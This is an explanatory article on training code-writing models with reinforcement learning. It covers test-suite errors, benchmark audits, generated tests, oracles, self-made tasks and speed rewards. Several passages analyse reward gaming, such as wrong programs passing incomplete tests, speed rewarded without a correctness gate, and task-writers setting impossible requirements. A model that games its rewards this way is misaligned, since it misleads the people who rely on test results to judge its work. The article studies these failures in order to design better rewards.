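False passes do more damage on hard tasks. Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts, 10 of them correct, and that the suite passes every correct program and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. On average 4.5 wrong programs pass, so about 69 per cent of the rewarded programs are correct. On a harder task with only one correct attempt, about five wrong programs pass and only 17 per cent of the rewarded programs are correct. In general, if a fraction *c* of the attempts is correct and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones pass, the correct share of the rewarded programs is:

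*c* / (*c* + *f*(1 − *c*))

To keep that share at 90 per cent, the suite can pass at most 1.2 per cent of wrong programs on the easier task and 0.11 per cent on the harder one. Tests therefore have to be stricter for harder tasks, and strictest for tasks at the limit of human ability.

GRPO makes this worse. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong but one passes the tests, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. Mistakes that the tests miss also tend to spread. Suppose no test for `incr_list` includes an empty list, and some attempts crash on one. Those attempts still get full reward, so training does nothing to discourage the crash. If the faulty version is also easier to write, it may become the usual one, even without the model deliberately exploiting gaps in the tests.

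If false failures cause the suite to reject every correct program, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If the suite rejects only some correct programs, the model learns whatever distinguishes the ones it accepts. For example, if a test required an error message with exact wording that the task description didn't mention, the model would learn to guess the wording that test writers prefer.

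Adding tests reduces false passes but can increase false failures, because each new test may be wrong. Under the pass-or-fail rule, a single wrong test rejects every correct program. If 1 per cent of tests have a wrong expected output, and the errors are independent, a suite of 20 tests has an 82 per cent chance of containing no wrong tests, and a suite of 100 has a 37 per cent chance.

### How often expert suites are wrong

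SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard measure of how well models fix problems in real software. Its 500 tasks come from the history of open-source projects. OpenAI had people check them in 2024, partly to remove tasks whose tests rejected correct solutions. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

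*OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, even if every other task was sound. The rate is probably lower outside the audit, because models often fail tasks with faulty tests.

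OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. If a description leaves out a requirement that the tests check, the tests can reward memory over skill, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass while one that solves the problem afresh may fail.

SWE-bench Pro had these problems too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, according to OpenAI, which then audited this benchmark as well. The news site NeuronFeed reports that about 30 per cent of the tasks had serious flaws, including tests that accepted only one particular implementation. Even if it passed every other task, a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the flawed ones, and its score doesn't show whether those solutions were correct.

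Both benchmarks used tests written by programmers who knew the projects, and specialists had reviewed at least one of the benchmarks. But the programmers wrote each test to check one particular change, usually their own, and a test can do that well and still reject a different correct solution. RL needs far more tasks than a benchmark, and nobody can audit hundreds of thousands by hand, so a training set built the same way probably has similar faults.

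### Where the tests come from

Good human-written tests are scarce. Ficek and colleagues gathered 22,000 problems from programming websites and two decades of contests, but only 3,219 remained for RL after they removed those with unreliable or slow tests. A natural response is to have a model write more tests.

*ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite 124,000 programming questions and propose about 20 tests for each. Many of the tests were wrong, so the researchers had a stronger coding model write a program for each question and dropped every test that the program failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests, leaving 89,000 questions with about 16 tests each.

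With a pass-or-fail reward, 80 updates on part of this data improved the score of a model fresh from pretraining by more than 25 per cent on an extended version of HumanEval. Two models that had already learned to follow instructions gained only 2.1 and 0.7 points on average across several benchmarks. Much of the larger gain may have come from learning to answer a question at all.

Because the filter keeps only tests that the stronger model's program passes, it also removes any test that would have exposed a fault in that program, such as a failure on a rare kind of input. A new program can therefore match the stronger model's program on these tests but never beat it. This makes the method useful for bringing a weak model up to the level of a better one, but much less useful for going beyond the best model.

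DeepSeek used people's programs to filter tests when it prepared some of the example solutions for R1. A model wrote scripts that generated test inputs, some of them large enough to make slow programs run out of time. The researchers discarded tests that programs known to be correct failed, then chose tests that caught programs known to be wrong. This is a better check than one model's opinion, but it requires programs whose correctness somebody has already established, which are available from contest websites but not for a company's new product.

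Even with such a supply, the usual standard may be too low for hard tasks. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) kept generated tests only if they accepted more than 90 per cent of correct submissions and rejected more than 90 per cent of wrong ones. If a suite is right at that limit and one attempt in ten is correct, then out of 100 attempts, nine correct programs and nine wrong ones would pass. Many of the suites kept are no doubt much better than the limit, but the rule does not guarantee it.

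Writing a test input is easier than knowing the right output, so another approach uses tests without expected outputs. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, had a model generate inputs and write several programs, then scored each program by how often its output matched the majority's. Programs that agreed on every input were still wrong 44.2 per cent of the time for a model with 4 billion parameters and 51.9 per cent for one with 8 billion. Programs written by the same model tend to contain the same mistakes, so their votes are not independent.

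An unreliable check can still be useful in training if the trainer knows which of its results to trust. Here, disagreement with the majority was more informative than agreement, since more than 91 per cent of the programs that agreed with the majority on half the inputs or fewer were wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore used the votes only to discourage programs with low agreement. The smaller model's first-attempt success rate then rose from 26.0 to 36.7 per cent. Rewarding agreement directly raised it only to 27.8 per cent and made the model less likely to find a correct solution in 16 tries.

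### An existing program as the oracle

If a program already does the job, its outputs can serve as the correct answers for testing a new one. Testers call such a source of correct answers an oracle. They run the old program on an input, record what it does, and require the new program to do the same. They can repeat this for as many inputs as they like without working out any answers by hand. When o3 compared a fast program with a slow, simple one, the slow program was an oracle that o3 had written itself.

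The benchmark MirrorCode uses existing programs in this way. Porting working software to another programming language offers the same opportunity, as with the July 2026 port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. In the *SWE-CoWork* assignments, an agent had to collect the requirements from six colleagues. An agent working on a port can find most of the requirements by running the old program, which gives an answer every time.

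This arrangement removes one source of error, because the expected output always matches what the old program does. Someone still has to choose good inputs, since a port can match the original on a million ordinary files and differ on a damaged one. Some behaviour is also hard to compare, such as what happens when two operations run at the same time and finish in a different order on each run.

An oracle also preserves the old program's bugs. If the original rounds a price incorrectly, a port that rounds it correctly fails the test. Users may depend on the incorrect result, so it isn't always clear that the port should change it. A port can at best match the original on this test, so any improvement in something else, such as speed or resistance to attack, has to be measured separately.

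### Behaviour that someone can specify

Some tests can reward a program for outperforming every existing one, because they can check an answer without anyone knowing how to find it. Suppose the task is to write a program that splits very large numbers into their prime factors. A script can multiply two large primes, give the program only the product, and check whether it returns the two primes. If the program does, it is correct for that number, whatever method it used. Whoever wrote the script may not know how to solve the problem quickly, and perhaps nobody does.

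A model can learn from tests to write a program that no human could write, as long as a human can specify what the program should do and the model sometimes succeeds. This helps explain why contest problems have been such good training material. Each one comes with an exact definition of a correct answer and a time limit for the program.

For most software, nobody has written down everything that matters. Even `incr_list` has requirements that are easy to miss. Here is another version:

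```
def incr_list(l):
    for i in range(len(l)):
        l[i] += 1
    return l
```

The function returns the right numbers for every list, so it passes any test suite that checks only the return value. But it also changes the list it was given. If another part of the program still needs the original numbers, the resulting error may appear far from this function. Even a mathematical proof covering every possible input would not reveal the problem if the specification mentioned only the returned list. One more test would catch it, but somebody has to think of the requirement first.

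## Whether a model can exceed the code it learned from

RL can use a test suite to reward a program that no human could write, but only after the model has written it. When RL begins, almost everything the model knows about programming comes from human code, and there are two reasons to doubt that it can get much beyond that code. Pretraining may make the model only as good as the people whose code it learns to predict, and RL may then only make it do more often what it could already do.

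### Predicting programmers can be harder than being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting all the text on the internet takes more intelligence than even the smartest person who wrote any of it has. For example, there is probably a list online in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply the primes, which is easy. A model reading from left to right sees the product first, so to predict the primes reliably it would have to factorise the product, which is much harder.

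Code has many passages like this. Developers often publish a checksum, a long number computed from the contents of a file, so that users can tell whether their copy is intact. Predicting a checksum exactly requires doing the whole calculation, which no programmer could do in their head. A more useful example is a two-line bug fix that took someone three days with a debugger. The model gets the old code and perhaps a bug report, and has to predict the two lines without doing any of that debugging.

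Human skill therefore sets no upper limit on how well a model could predict, but training may not take a model past human skill. Lists of primes are such a small part of the data that a model can fail at them with almost no effect on its average prediction error. Some of what a better predictor learns is also useless for programming, such as which typing mistakes a tired developer tends to make.

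A model that predicts code very well does not write excellent programs by default. When it continues a beginner's file, the most probable next line is one that a beginner would write. Chen and colleagues observed something like this in their 2021 paper on Codex. They put other functions before each problem, some correct and some with subtle bugs. After buggy functions, the models wrote worse code than they were capable of, even when the prompt also told them to write correct code. The gap was wider for larger models.

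Later models were also trained with RL on test results, which penalizes bugs regardless of the preceding code, so the size of the effect in 2021 is weak evidence about current models. But the result shows that a model can have skill it doesn't use, and some of the improvement from RL may come from getting the model to use it.

### What a majority vote can fix

Pretraining can also produce a model that performs better than everyone in its data, because their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose three programmers answer a long list of yes-or-no questions about code, such as whether a loop should include the last item. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

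0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

A model trained on all their answers learns how common each answer is. If it samples answers in those proportions, it is right 80 per cent of the time, like the programmers. If it always gives the more common answer, it is right 89.6 per cent of the time.

A setting called temperature moves a model between these two behaviours. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. At a lower temperature *τ*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.1 raises the first to about 0.99.

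*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves that a model sampling at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best expert in its data if every expert contributes equally on every kind of input. The model's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. At a low temperature, the model can beat the best expert if the most common answer is good often enough.

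In a test on chess, three small models learned to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. Each was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, where a higher rating means a stronger player. The data contained moves and results but no rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Much of the gain came from particular positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the explanation that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

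The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in its training data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player and a 2000 player. In this experiment, removing mistakes raised the models to about 1500 at most. AlphaZero, which learned from the results of its own games, became superhuman.

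A vote also can't produce an algorithm that nobody in the training data thought of. If one programmer in a thousand thought of a better algorithm, the other 999 outvote that programmer, and lowering the temperature makes the better algorithm even less likely to appear. Mistakes that most programmers share survive the vote too. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that their result is not evidence that models can produce solutions human experts couldn't devise.

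*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways a model can outperform every contributor to its training data. It can learn from specialists who each write mainly about their own field, and so gain a wider range than any of them. It can also combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could. Programming offers plenty of room for such combinations. In *FrontierCS 2*, Muse Wonder 1.0 improved a private database lookup with a construction known from disk arrays, although that model's training presumably went well beyond imitation. The taxonomy does not cover the discovery of skills that are entirely missing from the data, a limitation stated in the paper.

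### Whether RL adds skill or only brings it out

A pass@k curve plots the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. At *k* = 1, it measures how often a single attempt works, which is the subject of the third premise. At a few hundred attempts, it measures how many problems the model can solve at all, which bears on the first premise.

The pass@k curves of a model before and after RL can cross. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10 per cent of its attempts and another in 2 per cent. After RL, it solves the easier problem 60 per cent of the time and never solves the harder one. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 6 to 30 per cent. But with 14 or more attempts per problem, the original model has the higher pass@k, because it sometimes solves the harder problem.

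Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models solved more problems than their starting models when both got one attempt at each, but fewer when both got many more. One of the programming experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters, trained for 832 updates on 12,000 problems. On about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20. They had 19 in common, so within the number of attempts made, the RL-trained model solved one problem that the starting model hadn't and failed to solve four that it had.

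They conclude that RL made the models better at finding solutions that the starting models already produced occasionally, but added no new reasoning. As further evidence, they measured how probable the RL-trained model's answers to two mathematics problems were under the starting model, and found that they were among the more probable ones. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts.

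In Go, by contrast, RL discovered strategies that no human had taught. Yue and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the number of possible actions. A Go system can begin with random moves and still finish a game, but a language model that wrote random tokens would almost never produce a working program. Pretraining makes success possible by concentrating the model's attempts on text that resembles human writing, but this also means that RL rarely has anything very different to reward.

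This finding supports the third premise fairly well, since RL clearly made good answers more common. It is less damaging to the first premise than it may seem, because the limit it finds is what the starting model can produce, and the best of a few hundred attempts by a strong starting model may already be better than an expert's program. OpenAI's win at AtCoder shows that models trained with RL can beat the best humans on closed tasks, whether RL created the skill or only brought it out.

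Errors in the tests also matter more when *k* is large, although Yue and colleagues argue that a model can hardly pass a full test suite by guessing. If 1 per cent of a model's attempts at a problem are wrong programs that the tests accept, 256 attempts have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. The problem then counts as solvable even if the model never solves it. A model that varies its answers more would probably benefit more from such errors, so they could account for some of the starting models' lead in programming.

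The experiments also used fairly small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues tried 32 attempts per group instead of eight, which slightly improved the RL-trained model's results at large *k* but did not close the gap. They left open whether much more RL would close it.

### Attempts to move the boundary

One reply is that the RL runs were too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued this in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites ProRL as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can make new problems solvable.

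Cai and colleagues tried a different remedy, which they tested on mathematics. Their training has three rounds, each with the same steps.

1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts it took to get the first correct answer.
2. A teacher model writes worked solutions for 20 to 43 problems that the model solved only after many attempts or not at all. The model trains on these solutions.
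3. The model then goes through ordinary RL on a selection of problems that leans towards the hard ones but includes enough solvable ones to produce rewards.

Across five models and three sets of test problems, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The starting models left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts (counting a problem once for each model that failed it), and the new training made 226 of these solvable. After training, 350 problems were unsolved, so the models had also lost 38 that they could solve before.

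Ordinary RL had mixed effects in the same experiments, which complicates the earlier finding. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, it lowered the pass@256 of a Llama model from 73.6 to 55.4 per cent but raised that of Qwen3-8B from 91.7 to 96.4 per cent. Whether RL narrows what a model can solve therefore seems to depend on the model and the training.

The curriculum results are good evidence that training can expand the set of problems a model can solve, but they don't show that RL found the new ideas. Cai and colleagues compared the full method with the starting models and with ordinary RL, so we can't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from the effect of the RL that followed. Yue and colleagues had already found that a stronger model's written reasoning makes new problems solvable. If a model is already the best in the world, there is no stronger model to write the solutions,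 and people can't write them for problems that no human has solved.

### How returns change with more RL

Yue and colleagues also followed one model through 450 updates on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on other problems from the same collection. All figures below are percentages of problems solved.

| Updates | Training problems, one attempt | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
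|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model's score on new problems with one attempt rose 14.9 points over the first 150 updates, 2.0 over the next 150 and 1.2 over the last 150, while it kept improving quickly on the training problems. Each update used 128 problems, so by the end the model had practised each of the 2,000 training problems about 29 times, and it was probably learning those particular problems more than mathematics in general. Progress on new problems might have slowed later if the training set had been larger.

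Further rounds of RL with a teacher's help also gave mixed results in the curriculum experiments. For one Qwen model, the number of training problems still unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 113 to 41 in the first round, then rose to 43 and 45. For another, it fell in every round, from 88 to 71, then 58, then 48.

These runs are small by the standards of AI companies. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, was trained for 10,400 updates. The progress from o1 to o3 shows that large gains can accompany more RL. When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it said that training the model had taken more than ten times as much computation as training o1. But o3 also had newer training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RL.

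### When success is too rare to learn from

If a model succeeds at a task once in 10,000 attempts, the pass@k formula gives a group of 16 attempts about a 0.16 per cent chance of containing a success. The trainer would need to run about 625 groups on that task to expect one success, and the groups without a success would give GRPO no training signal.

A modest improvement in the model's chance of success would make a large difference. Raising it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 would increase the share of groups that contain a success from about 15 per cent to about 81 per cent. Cai and colleagues show that a task is most likely to produce a group with both successes and failures when the model solves it half the time. Tasks at the limit of a model's ability are therefore the least efficient to train on.

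Temporary help can make a model succeed often enough for RL to start working. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) tried this with Q, an unusual programming language that is used for financial data and is rare in public code. Their starting model solved none of the test problems. After ordinary RL, with partial credit for each test passed, it wrote valid Q 89 per cent of the time but solved only 5.0 per cent of the problems. In another run, they began by putting two worked examples before half the training prompts and reduced that share to zero by the end of training. The resulting model solved 26.3 per cent of the problems without examples in the prompt.

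The examples gave the model early successes that RL could reinforce, and the model kept the skill after the examples were removed. The examples came from a bank of 50 programs that somebody had already verified, so the method helps with tasks that are new to the model only if someone has already solved them.

### Tasks that models make for themselves

Another way to deal with rare success is to give the model a series of easier tasks that lead up to the hard one. People can't write enough of these tasks, so researchers have had models write them.

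Haluptzok and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, used programming puzzles. A puzzle is a short program that checks an answer, such as this one:

```
def puzzle(x):
    return x > 0 and x * x == 1522756
```

A solver has to find an input that makes the function return True, in this case 1234. The model wrote both puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter discarded the solutions that failed, and the model trained on the rest. Its accuracy on test problems more than doubled. The interpreter added information the model did not have, namely which of its solutions worked.

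In Absolute Zero, a 2025 method, one model also writes the tasks and solves them, but it gets a reward for writing good tasks. This reward is one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always fails or always succeeds. The reward is 0.875 for a task solved in one of eight attempts and 0.125 for a task solved in seven of eight. As the solver improves, the reward for tasks that used to be hard falls, so the model has to write harder ones.

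The same arrangement can work on existing software. One copy of a model inserts a bug into a working project and another tries to fix it, with the project's tests used to check the repair. The first copy's reward is higher when the second often fails but sometimes succeeds. The Qwen team's pipeline produced bug-fixing tasks without having models compete, and kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail.

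In chess, self-play keeps the difficulty right almost automatically, because both sides improve together and every game has a valid result. A failed programming task is harder to interpret, because the solver may have been too weak or the task may have been impossible. If the task-writer were rewarded whenever the solver failed, it could earn a high reward by writing contradictory requirements.

Requiring the task-writer to supply a working solution rules out impossible tasks. If the task is to fix an inserted bug, the original code is the solution. The tasks can still be hard for the model to solve, since some problems are much easier to set than to solve. For example, a task-writer can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, or insert a bug whose cause is hard to trace from its effects.

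However, a solver may learn nothing from a task even when the task has a known solution. For example, the task-writer could compute a checksum from a random password and ask for the password, which the solver would almost never find. Absolute Zero gives the task-writer no reward for tasks that are never solved. This rule removes such tasks, but it also removes hard tasks that the solver might have learned from later.

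Neither rule makes a task relevant to what people want. A model could write endless number puzzles that are solvable and suitably difficult, and become excellent only at those. Real projects help because they contain the libraries, file formats and awkward old code that working programmers deal with. A bug-writer can still drift towards bugs that no human would make, so someone has to compare the tasks with real bug reports from time to time.

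Bug repair is also limited because the fixer succeeds when the project passes its tests again, and the original code already passed them. Such tasks can make a model better than people at finding faults, but the repaired project need not be any better than the one its programmers wrote.

### Resembling the human's change, or improving on it

A trainer can avoid running tests by comparing the model's change to the code with a human's. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) did this with records of real bug fixes from GitHub. The reward was −1 if the model's answer was in the wrong format. Otherwise it ranged from 0 to 1 according to how closely the text of the model's change matched the human's, with 1 for an exact match.

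The measure counts matching characters, so it can mislead in the same way as BLEU. If the human's line for `incr_list` is `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, the wrong version with `i - 1` scores 0.96, because only one of its 25 characters differs. The following line returns the right numbers and scores about 0.46:

```
return list(map(lambda n: n + 1, l))
```

Despite this, the method worked. Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters for 1,600 updates, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per update. When they told the models which files to change and allowed one attempt, the original Llama model fixed 5.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, partly because most of its answers were in the wrong format. A version trained directly on example solutions fixed 29.6 per cent, and the RL-trained model fixed 34.8 per cent. The RL-trained model reached 41.0 per cent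 when it generated 500 candidate changes per problem and used generated tests to choose among them, a record at the time for models under 100 billion parameters. It also improved at mathematics, which wasn't part of this training.

Rewarding a model for how closely its change resembles a competent programmer's is evidently useful when the model is much less skilled than that programmer. It also lets the model learn even when none of its attempts is fully right. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, the average reward stayed near zero throughout training.

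For a model at or above the programmer's level, however, the training signal discourages improvement, because the human's change always gets the highest possible score and anything better gets a lower one. If the human fixed a crash by adding a special case and the model removed the underlying fault, training would push the model towards the special case. More computation would only make the model better at reproducing the human's choice. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage different solutions that work equally well.

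A reward based on what the program does avoids this, because the model no longer has to match the text of the human's change. Pass-or-fail tests give both the special case and the deeper repair a score of 1, so the model can produce either without penalty. To push it towards the better one, the reward has to score better programs higher even when both are correct.

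## Speed as a training signal

Run time can distinguish between programs that pass the same tests. A script can time each program, so nobody has to judge the code. Human skill doesn't limit the score either, because a program can set a record with a method that no expert knows, and run time can keep falling until it reaches the hardware's limit.

A reward for speed needs a correctness gate, a rule that gives credit for speed only if the program passes its tests. Without this gate, the highest reward would go to the fastest possible `incr_list`, which returns an empty list without looking at its input.

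Training on correctness alone doesn't make programs fast. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues at Meta and the French research institute Inria trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on contest problems, using ordinary pass-or-fail tests (*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, 2026). Between updates 1,000 and 10,000, the share of its attempts that were correct rose from 49.2 to 54.8 per cent. The share that were both correct and faster than at least half of human solutions fell slightly, from 22.2 to 21.1 per cent.

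### Why adding run time barely worked

Chambon and colleagues kept the tests and gave faster correct programs a higher reward, but this made almost no difference to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (second row of the table below). The last three rows show the results after they changed the tests and then the reward. All figures are percentages of first attempts, and "top 30%" means that the program was correct and ranked among the fastest 30 per cent of human solutions to the same problem.

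| Tests and reward | Correct | Top 50% | Top 30% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests, correctness only | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Original tests, plus run time | 44.9 | 18.9 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| New tests, correctness only | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| New tests, plus run time | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| New tests, reward for reaching the top 30% | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 | 6.0 |

The original tests took 88 milliseconds on average, which is too short to time reliably because a computer's other work can easily shift a measurement by tens of milliseconds. Small inputs also hide the differences that matter most. Suppose one program needs *n*² steps for a list of *n* items, another needs *n* log₂ *n*, and the computer does ten million steps a second. With 100 items they take 1 millisecond and 0.07 milliseconds, a difference that noise can hide. With 100,000 items they take 17 minutes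 and 0.17 seconds.

The researchers therefore had a language model write ten input generators for each problem, with many of the inputs large. They drew 15 tests from each generator and kept those for which human solutions agreed on the output. This added 352,740 tests for speed and 430,215 for correctness. For the work on speed, they kept only the 1,302 problems on which human solutions differed enough in run time, using about 1,000 for training and the rest for testing. The new tests raised the share of problems that met this standard from at most 3.8 per cent to 48.2 per cent. Training on problems that didn't meet the standard cut the model's top-30% score by 43.5 per cent.

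The machine that did the timing mattered just as much. The researchers first timed programs on the same computers that ran the training, which were busy with other work. When they reran unchanged programs there, a program's rank among the human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average, so one in the top 30 per cent could easily land in the bottom half on the next run. They then moved the timing to a separate cluster that isolates each program, and corrected for periods when the whole cluster ran faster or slower. After that, a program's rank moved by about 3 points between runs, far less than the average gap of 47 points between strong and weak solutions.

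### Turning a time into a reward

Running times are hard to compare across problems, because half a second may be fast for one and slow for another. Chambon and colleagues therefore ranked each program against human solutions on every speed test and averaged the ranks. In their most successful version, the reward was +1 if the program passed all the correctness tests and its average rank was in the top 30 per cent, and −1 otherwise.

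Weaker gates led to fewer correct programs. After training that rewarded speed without requiring correctness, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote no correct programs. When the reward was a score for speed added to a score for correctness, 35.8 per cent of its programs were correct, compared with 46.2 per cent under the strict gate, because a fast wrong program still earned part of the reward.

More surprisingly, a finer reward worked worse than a coarse one. One version gave correct programs separate credit for speed. When that credit rose gradually with rank instead of depending on the top-30% threshold, the top-50% score fell from 29.8 to 24.3 per cent. The researchers think a threshold filters out some timing noise, since most small changes in rank don't move a program across it.

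GRPO can also amplify measurement noise. Suppose eight programs are equally fast, but one gets a slightly better timing and so a slightly higher graded reward. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, that program gets an advantage of +2.65 however small the difference is. The team stopped dividing by the standard deviation and used more attempts per problem and larger batches.

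With these changes the method also worked on CWM, Meta's 32-billion-parameter coding model. After ordinary RL on the original tests, 30.7 per cent of its programs were correct and faster than at least half of the human solutions. The new tests alone raised this to 35.6 per cent, and adding the speed reward raised it to 50.4 per cent, so about three quarters of the gain came from the speed reward. The share of correct programs, whatever their speed, stayed at about 70 per cent.

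Dividing these figures by the share of correct programs shows how the model's correct programs compare with the human reference solutions. Before, 44 per cent ranked in the faster half, so they were a little slower than typical human solutions. Afterwards, 72 per cent did, and 14 per cent ranked in the fastest tenth. The model was now faster than the typical contestant, but still far from matching the fastest one on most problems.

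The method takes a lot of compute. Training CWM took about a day and a half on 256 high-end GPUs, and the longer tests added about 25 per cent to the training time. Before each run, the team checked the reward offline by scoring human solutions of known speed and seeing whether the faster ones scored higher.

*Making Execution Time a Trainable Reward for Code Generation* (2026) is a shorter account of the same approach on the same 7-billion-parameter model. It reports a rise from 18.1 to 27.7 per cent under a speed requirement, with most of the model's correctness intact.

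### What the faster models had learned

A program can run faster because it uses a better algorithm or because it reads its input more efficiently. To find out which, Chambon and colleagues compared the fastest correct program from 20 attempts by the speed-trained CWM with the fastest from 20 attempts by the version trained only on correctness. The speed-trained model's program was faster in 200 of the 224 comparisons that had a clear winner. Another language model then classified the reasons for the speed differences.

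Better handling of input and output explained 47 per cent of the classified comparisons, and small savings such as stopping a loop early explained 34 per cent. In 13 per cent, the speed-trained model's program had a better complexity class than the correctness-trained model's, meaning that its run time grows more slowly with input size, for example as *n* log *n* instead of *n*². The fastest human solutions had a better complexity class than the same correctness-trained model's programs in 22 per cent of cases. The reward doesn't depend on why a program is fast, so a simple trick for reading input can earn as much as a new algorithm.

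The classifications are rough. The judging model correctly picked the faster of two programs only 68 per cent of the time, and the researchers left out the pairs it couldn't explain. But when they checked its labels by hand, the complexity classes were right in 94.8 per cent of cases.

The fastest human solution beat the best of the model's 20 attempts on 153 of 227 problems, and the model won the other 74. Those human solutions may not be the best that people could write, because contestants usually need only to finish within a time limit, and many had little reason to optimise further. The 74 wins show that the model can sometimes beat a fast human solution, but not that it can beat an expert trying to write the fastest possible program.

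Yue and colleagues found that ordinary RL only made existing good answers more frequent. This training seems to have done more. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the chance that at least one of ten attempts reached the top 10 per cent rose from 7.4 to 18.6 per cent. But ten attempts are too few to settle the question, because Yue and colleagues saw the starting models overtake the trained ones at hundreds of attempts.

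Training for speed had side effects. CWM's share of correct first attempts on LiveCodeBench fell from 56.4 to 53.9 per cent, mostly because of hard problems. The speed-trained models also tended to leave out class wrappers and other structure that slows a program slightly but that other software may need in order to call it. This is a small example of the fifth premise failing, because improving the measured quality made an unmeasured one worse.

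### Rewards that stop at the best human

A reward can be perfectly accurate and still give a model no incentive to write faster programs than the best human. Suppose a baseline program for a task takes 10 seconds, an expert's program takes 4, and the model writes a correct program that takes 2. The reward formula determines how much higher the model's program scores than the expert's.

- A rank among human solutions reaches its maximum once the program beats all of them. With a top-30% threshold, it stops even earlier.
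- The share of the gap closed is (10 − *t*) / (10 − 4), where *t* is the program's time in seconds. If the trainer limits it to 1, it stops at the expert's time.
- The fraction of time saved is 1 − *t*/10. It keeps rising as the program gets faster, but by less and less, and never exceeds 1.
- The raw speed-up is 10/*t*. It doubles every time the run time halves, without limit.

The next table gives the rewards for five run times, assuming that the expert's program is the fastest of 100 human solutions and that 30 of the 100 take 6 seconds or less. The gap column includes the fixed bonuses from RLPF, a method described below.

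| Run time | Top-30% threshold | Share of gap closed, with bonuses | Fraction of time saved | Raw speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s (baseline) | −1 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 s | −1 | 0.66 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 s (expert) | +1 | 1.26 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 s (model) | +1 | 1.26 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 1 s | +1 | 1.26 | 0.9 | 10 |

Under the first two formulas, the model's 2-second program earns the same reward as the expert's 4-second one. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group take 4 seconds or less, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model can still write a faster program, as CWM's 74 wins show, but training no longer pushes it to do so.

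The second formula comes from *RLPF* (reinforcement learning from performance feedback), by Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026). It adds 0.16 for beating the baseline and 0.10 for matching the expert, and gives every correct program at least 0.15. Failed programs get between −0.05 and 0.10 depending on how far they got. For example, a program that doesn't compile gets 0, and one that runs but gives a wrong answer gets 0.10. Because failed programs get different scores, the model can learn from groups in which every attempt fails, and any correct program still scores higher than any failed one.

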